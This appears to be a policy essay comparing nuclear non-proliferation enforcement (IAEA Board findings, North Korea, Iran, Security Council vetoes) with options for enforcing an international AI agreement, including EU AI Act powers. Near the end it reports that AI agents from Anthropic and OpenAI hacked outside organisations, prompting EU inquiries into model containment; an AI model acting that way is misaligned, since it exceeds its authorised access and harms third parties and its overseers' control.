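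Inspectors report a suspected violation to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. It must then report the violation to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly, and call on the state to correct it. The Statute sets no deadline for the Board's report, and the Board has sometimes waited months or years.

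Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state if the agency cannot verify that all nuclear material is accounted for, even without proof that the state is building a bomb. A government that keeps inspectors out therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that they have found nothing.

The agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop its assistance and ask for its equipment back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's rights as a member. A country that has its own uranium and engineers loses little from these measures.

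The Security Council can do much more. It can order every UN member to stop trading with a state, or authorise the use of force. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. These are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Even when the Council agrees on sanctions, each government has to apply them through its own laws.

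The Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya were easy cases because their governments chose to admit what they or their predecessors had done. In the harder case of Syria, the Board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 2011 for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007, but the Council took no action.

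### North Korea leaves the treaty

In March 1993, a month after the IAEA asked for its special inspection, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The treaty allows this on three months' notice if a member decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In May the Security Council, with China abstaining, called on North Korea to reconsider but did not threaten sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

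In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Board responded that June by stopping all assistance except medical projects, and North Korea left the IAEA within days, though it remained in the NPT. The American government considered bombing the reactor but negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

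The freeze lasted eight years and collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February.

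North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme, thirteen and a half years after the Board's first report. North Korea has since carried out five more tests. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. Inspectors have not been in the country since 2009. The Board was still discussing the case in September 2026, when it heard the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026).

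The United States made a bargain outside the formal procedure that kept the plutonium plants shut for eight years, which was more than the procedure itself achieved. The case also exposed a gap in the NPT, since a state can acquire nuclear skills as a member and then leave. An AI agreement could require a departing state to give up whatever it had received as a member. That would be easy to enforce for access to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, but very hard for chips already delivered.

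### Iran from 2002 to the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years. Britain, France and Germany wanted time to negotiate, and persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment temporarily. The IAEA Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006.

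Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that same month, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Because of the referral, inspectors lost much of their access ten months before the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The Council added more sanctions until 2010, while Iran installed thousands more centrifuges. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks later did more damage to its economy.

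In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the Council and Germany. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, with enrichment capped at 3.67 per cent, and it accepted far more monitoring than the NPT requires. American officials estimated that the limits raised the time Iran would need to enrich uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the other parties lifted most of their sanctions.

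The negotiators also agreed a "snapback" rule that stopped permanent members from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying with it. The Trump administration objected that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts, and that its nuclear limits were too weak. Iran observed the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. It again stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. Inspectors had verified Iran's compliance correctly, but they had no influence over whether the United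 States kept its own commitments.

### The finding of June 2025 and the attacks

An older dispute brought Iran back before the Board. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and had been asking for an explanation since 2019. In November 2024 the Board ordered a comprehensive assessment of the evidence, which the IAEA delivered on 31 May 2025. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations" amounted to non-compliance.

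Iran told the agency the same day that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, as Reuters reported. The United States attacked three sites on 22 June. By the time the fighting stopped two days later, the attacks had hit an unfinished reactor and seven facilities containing nuclear material.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium just before the attacks. About 8,400 kg of this was gas enriched to 5 per cent or less, and 184.1 kg was enriched up to 20 per cent. The most worrying part was the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them.

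Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran (IAEA (2025)) but not to any of the bombed ones. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which took effect at the end of September. In November the Board told Iran to account for its uranium "without delay", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). Iran then declared the Cairo agreement void.

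The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the first days the IAEA focused on the risk of a radiation leak and found no rise above normal levels (IAEA (2026)). News reports differ on how much the new war has damaged nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says some sites have been hit, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* says there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025.

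### The return to the Security Council

Fifteen months passed between the Board's finding and its report to the Council. In June 2026 the Board voted to demand access and information once more (Stephanie Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, Associated Press, 2026). It referred Iran to the Council on 9 September, for the first time in 20 years (*UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, ABC News, 2026).

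| Date | Body | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Board | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Board | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2006 | Security Council | First sanctions | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Board | New finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Board | Demand for access and information | 21 | 3 | 10 |
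| September 2026 | Board | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| September 2026 | Security Council | Extension of the sanctions panel (vetoed) | 11 | 2 | 2 |

Russia and China voted for both the referral and the sanctions in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that they opposed the 2026 referral, saying that it lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The procedure was the same both times, but relations among the permanent members were much worse in 2026.

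Eight days after the referral, the United States asked the Council to extend the work of the experts who monitor the restored sanctions. Eleven members voted in favor and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). Russia argued that the resolution behind the 2015 agreement had expired in October 2025, so the Council had nothing left to discuss (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The snapback had restored the sanctions despite opposition from Russia and China, but the two countries could still veto an extension of the experts' work.

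Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of every veto. It can make a country explain its veto but cannot overrule it. In the Assembly's debate on Iran on 1 October, China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and on attacks "in the midst of negotiations" (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

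### What inspectors can see in Iran now

In the three months before the Board's meeting of November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They do not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains uranium, though diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed. They also do not know what happened to the highly enriched uranium. In its report that month, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

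Iran's ambassador to the agency says the attacks have made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle. Iran also fears that the United States, which sits on the Board, will obtain what inspectors learn and use it to choose targets. Iran is still legally required to admit inspectors, but its fear is understandable, because several of the sites it had opened to them were later bombed.

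The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, which twenty years of resolutions had failed to shut down. They also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. Threatening to sabotage a dangerous AI project, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose in "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", could also undermine inspections, because a government that expects an attack on its data centres will be reluctant to tell inspectors where they are.

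### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time, and there are nine today: the five the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

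Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for judging the NPT. He was defending his efforts to ban nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger. Also, a country that can build a bomb may not want one. A simple comparison between the treaty's members and the states that stayed out is misleading too, because the two groups had different aims.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 states want a nuclear bomb. A new treaty has no effect on any state's behaviour, but 75 of the 80 states that don't want a bomb join it, along with five of the 20 that do. All 20 then try to build one. Only 6 per cent of members are seeking a bomb, compared with 75 per cent of non-members. The treaty appears to work extremely well even though it has done nothing, which statisticians call a selection problem.

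Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's general willingness to accept treaty commitments from its record of joining other treaties, then compared NPT members with non-members that were about equally willing. The members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This is evidence that the treaty helped, but a state's readiness to sign other treaties is only a rough guide to whether it wants a bomb. Few states have tried to build one, so the result depends on a small number of cases. The study also measures the effect of membership as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of IAEA inspections from that of the promise itself or the export rules that came with it.

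### Assistance that raised the risk

Other studies suggest that the IAEA's mandate to promote civil nuclear energy worked against its inspections. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk.

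In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied about three decades of the IAEA's own technical assistance projects. They found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Selection is a problem here too, but in the opposite direction. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil help, so the ambition may explain the assistance. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller also disputes the broader fear that civil programmes lead to weapons. He argues that a power programme gives a country skills it could use to build a bomb, but also draws foreign attention and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions, because its reactors depend on foreign supplies.

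These results are compatible, because the treaty may have reduced the number of governments that tried to build a bomb, while assistance made the task easier for those that tried anyway. Brown and Kaplow's finding is the most useful for an AI agency, because it suggests that what an agency shares matters more than how much. Letting a hospital use a finished medical model is like the IAEA's help with radiotherapy, while teaching a government's engineers to train frontier models is closer to help with the fuel cycle.

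### Alliances, pressure and cost

American protection and the cost of a bomb also discouraged some countries from building one, and American threats stopped others. When South Korea tried to buy a plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, the United States threatened to reconsider its whole relationship with the country, and South Korea gave up the purchase. Taiwan ended its weapons work under similar pressure in 1988. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design but never made the material for a bomb.

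The effect of pressure is also hard to measure, because pressure works best when the threat alone is enough. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that governments that depended on the United States expected sanctions and so did not start weapons programmes. The programmes that did start were mostly in countries with less to lose from sanctions. Anyone who looks only at the sanctions the United States imposed will therefore underestimate how well sanctions work.

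The IAEA is still useful even if these explanations are right. An ally can threaten to withdraw its protection only if it knows about the programme, and a government may find it easier to do without a bomb if inspectors confirm that its neighbours have none. The NPT and its inspections probably did limit proliferation, with a great deal of help from American power. An AI agreement could get similar help against a middle power that needs American chips or protection, but it could not count on that help against the United States or China.

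### How five agreements dealt with violations

Wasil and colleagues compare the IAEA with four other arrangements for technologies with both civil and military uses. One of them, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a voluntary group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology.

| Agreement | Who checks | Who decides | Violation or dispute | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
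| NPT and IAEA | International inspectors | The Board, then the Security Council | Iran's secret nuclear work | UN sanctions, then the 2015 agreement |
| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms | Each side inspects the other | A joint commission, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | A council of 41 states and a conference of all members | Syria kept using chemical weapons | Members suspended Syria's rights in 2021 |
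| Wassenaar Arrangement | Nobody | All members, by consensus | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists | Other members set their own controls |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Members consult one another | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme | None until defectors exposed it |

The strongest argument for inspectors comes from biological weapons. The Soviet programme employed more than 50,000 people and ran from 1973 to 1991, and other governments learned its full extent only from scientists who defected. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will need robust verification, and that enforcement is difficult because bodies such as the IAEA must rely on the Security Council, where Russia also protected Syria.

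Each of the five arrangements in the sample was searched for an instance of non-compliance, and every one appears with a failure, so the sample cannot show how often such agreements prevent violations. It is better at showing what happens after a violation. The chemical weapons body has somewhat more power to respond than the paper's summary suggests, since its members suspended Syria's rights themselves, without the Council.

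When a member of that body demands a challenge inspection, it also goes ahead by default unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. As with the Iranian snapback, a divided council cannot protect a suspect by failing to agree. An AI agreement could adopt the same principle for inspections and for cutting off chips. But if a finding automatically triggers penalties, governments may avoid making one. Britain, France and Germany put off Iran's referral for more than two years partly because they wanted to negotiate first.

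### The time it takes to act

In Iran's first case, four years and four months passed between the disclosures of August 2002 and the first UN sanctions. In the second, the Board took fifteen months just to move from its finding to a referral, as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2.

Such delays are less harmful in the nuclear case, because a state needs years to build enrichment plants and sanctions can still raise the cost meanwhile. A forbidden training run may be over in weeks, and the compute needed to repeat it then falls by a factor of about three each year. A run that takes 32,000 H100 chips at the time of the violation would take about 8,000 after fifteen months. After four years and four months it would take fewer than 300, and many organisations could carry it out.

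An agency would therefore have to be able to stop a run before it finished, or at least secure the weights before anyone copied them. No international nuclear body has had to act within days. Governments could agree in advance that a data centre must pause when inspectors raise a serious question and stay paused until they have an answer. A false alarm would then delay the company's work, which the company would tolerate more readily if the pause had a short fixed limit.

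### Who could act against the United States or China?

The United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council, so either could veto any measure against itself. The nuclear system never had to overcome this problem because it left the permanent members' arsenals alone and penalized weaker countries. Even then, it often failed when one of those countries had a powerful ally.

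Allies have some economic leverage over the United States, since American companies depend on Dutch chip-making machines and on chips from Taiwan and South Korea. The governments of these countries could in theory withhold them, but they are unlikely to try because they depend on the United States for their defence. The United States has already used up part of its own leverage over China by restricting chip exports before any agreement exists.

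The START treaties are a more realistic precedent for these two countries. Neither the United States nor Russia could punish the other through an institution, so each enforced the treaty by being ready to stop complying itself. This worked while both wanted the limits. After Russia halted inspections over the war in Ukraine, both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other. The last treaty expired in February 2026. A similar AI agreement would be easier to negotiate than a world agency, but it would depend on relations between the two governments as much as START did.

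### Enforcement by a large market

The European Union can act against AI companies without going through the Security Council. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

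The Commission can demand documents, and if those are not enough it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. In effect, it does the work of the IAEA's inspectors and Board and of the UN Security Council. No foreign government can veto its decisions, though a company can challenge them in the EU's courts.

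The first test may come soon. Reuters (December 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

That is fast by the IAEA's standards, since OpenAI's incident happened in July. But the Commission took two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to go from opening a case against the social network X under its law on online platforms to imposing a fine. If an AI case took as long, the models would be obsolete before it ended.

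The law may also be weakest in the most dangerous cases. It does not cover military AI, and it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could answer that its own guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, but courts have not settled the question.

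Market access works as a sanction because these companies want European customers, much as reactor owners wanted American fuel. A company can avoid the sanction by not selling in Europe, and losing market access would not hurt a government that trains a model for its own use. The EU cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without the owner's consent. Its rules may still affect how companies behave elsewhere, because one safety procedure for the whole world is often cheaper than two.

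The American government could protect its companies even without a veto. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology firms. The Commission can fine a company without American approval, but any retaliation would harm the EU's member states.
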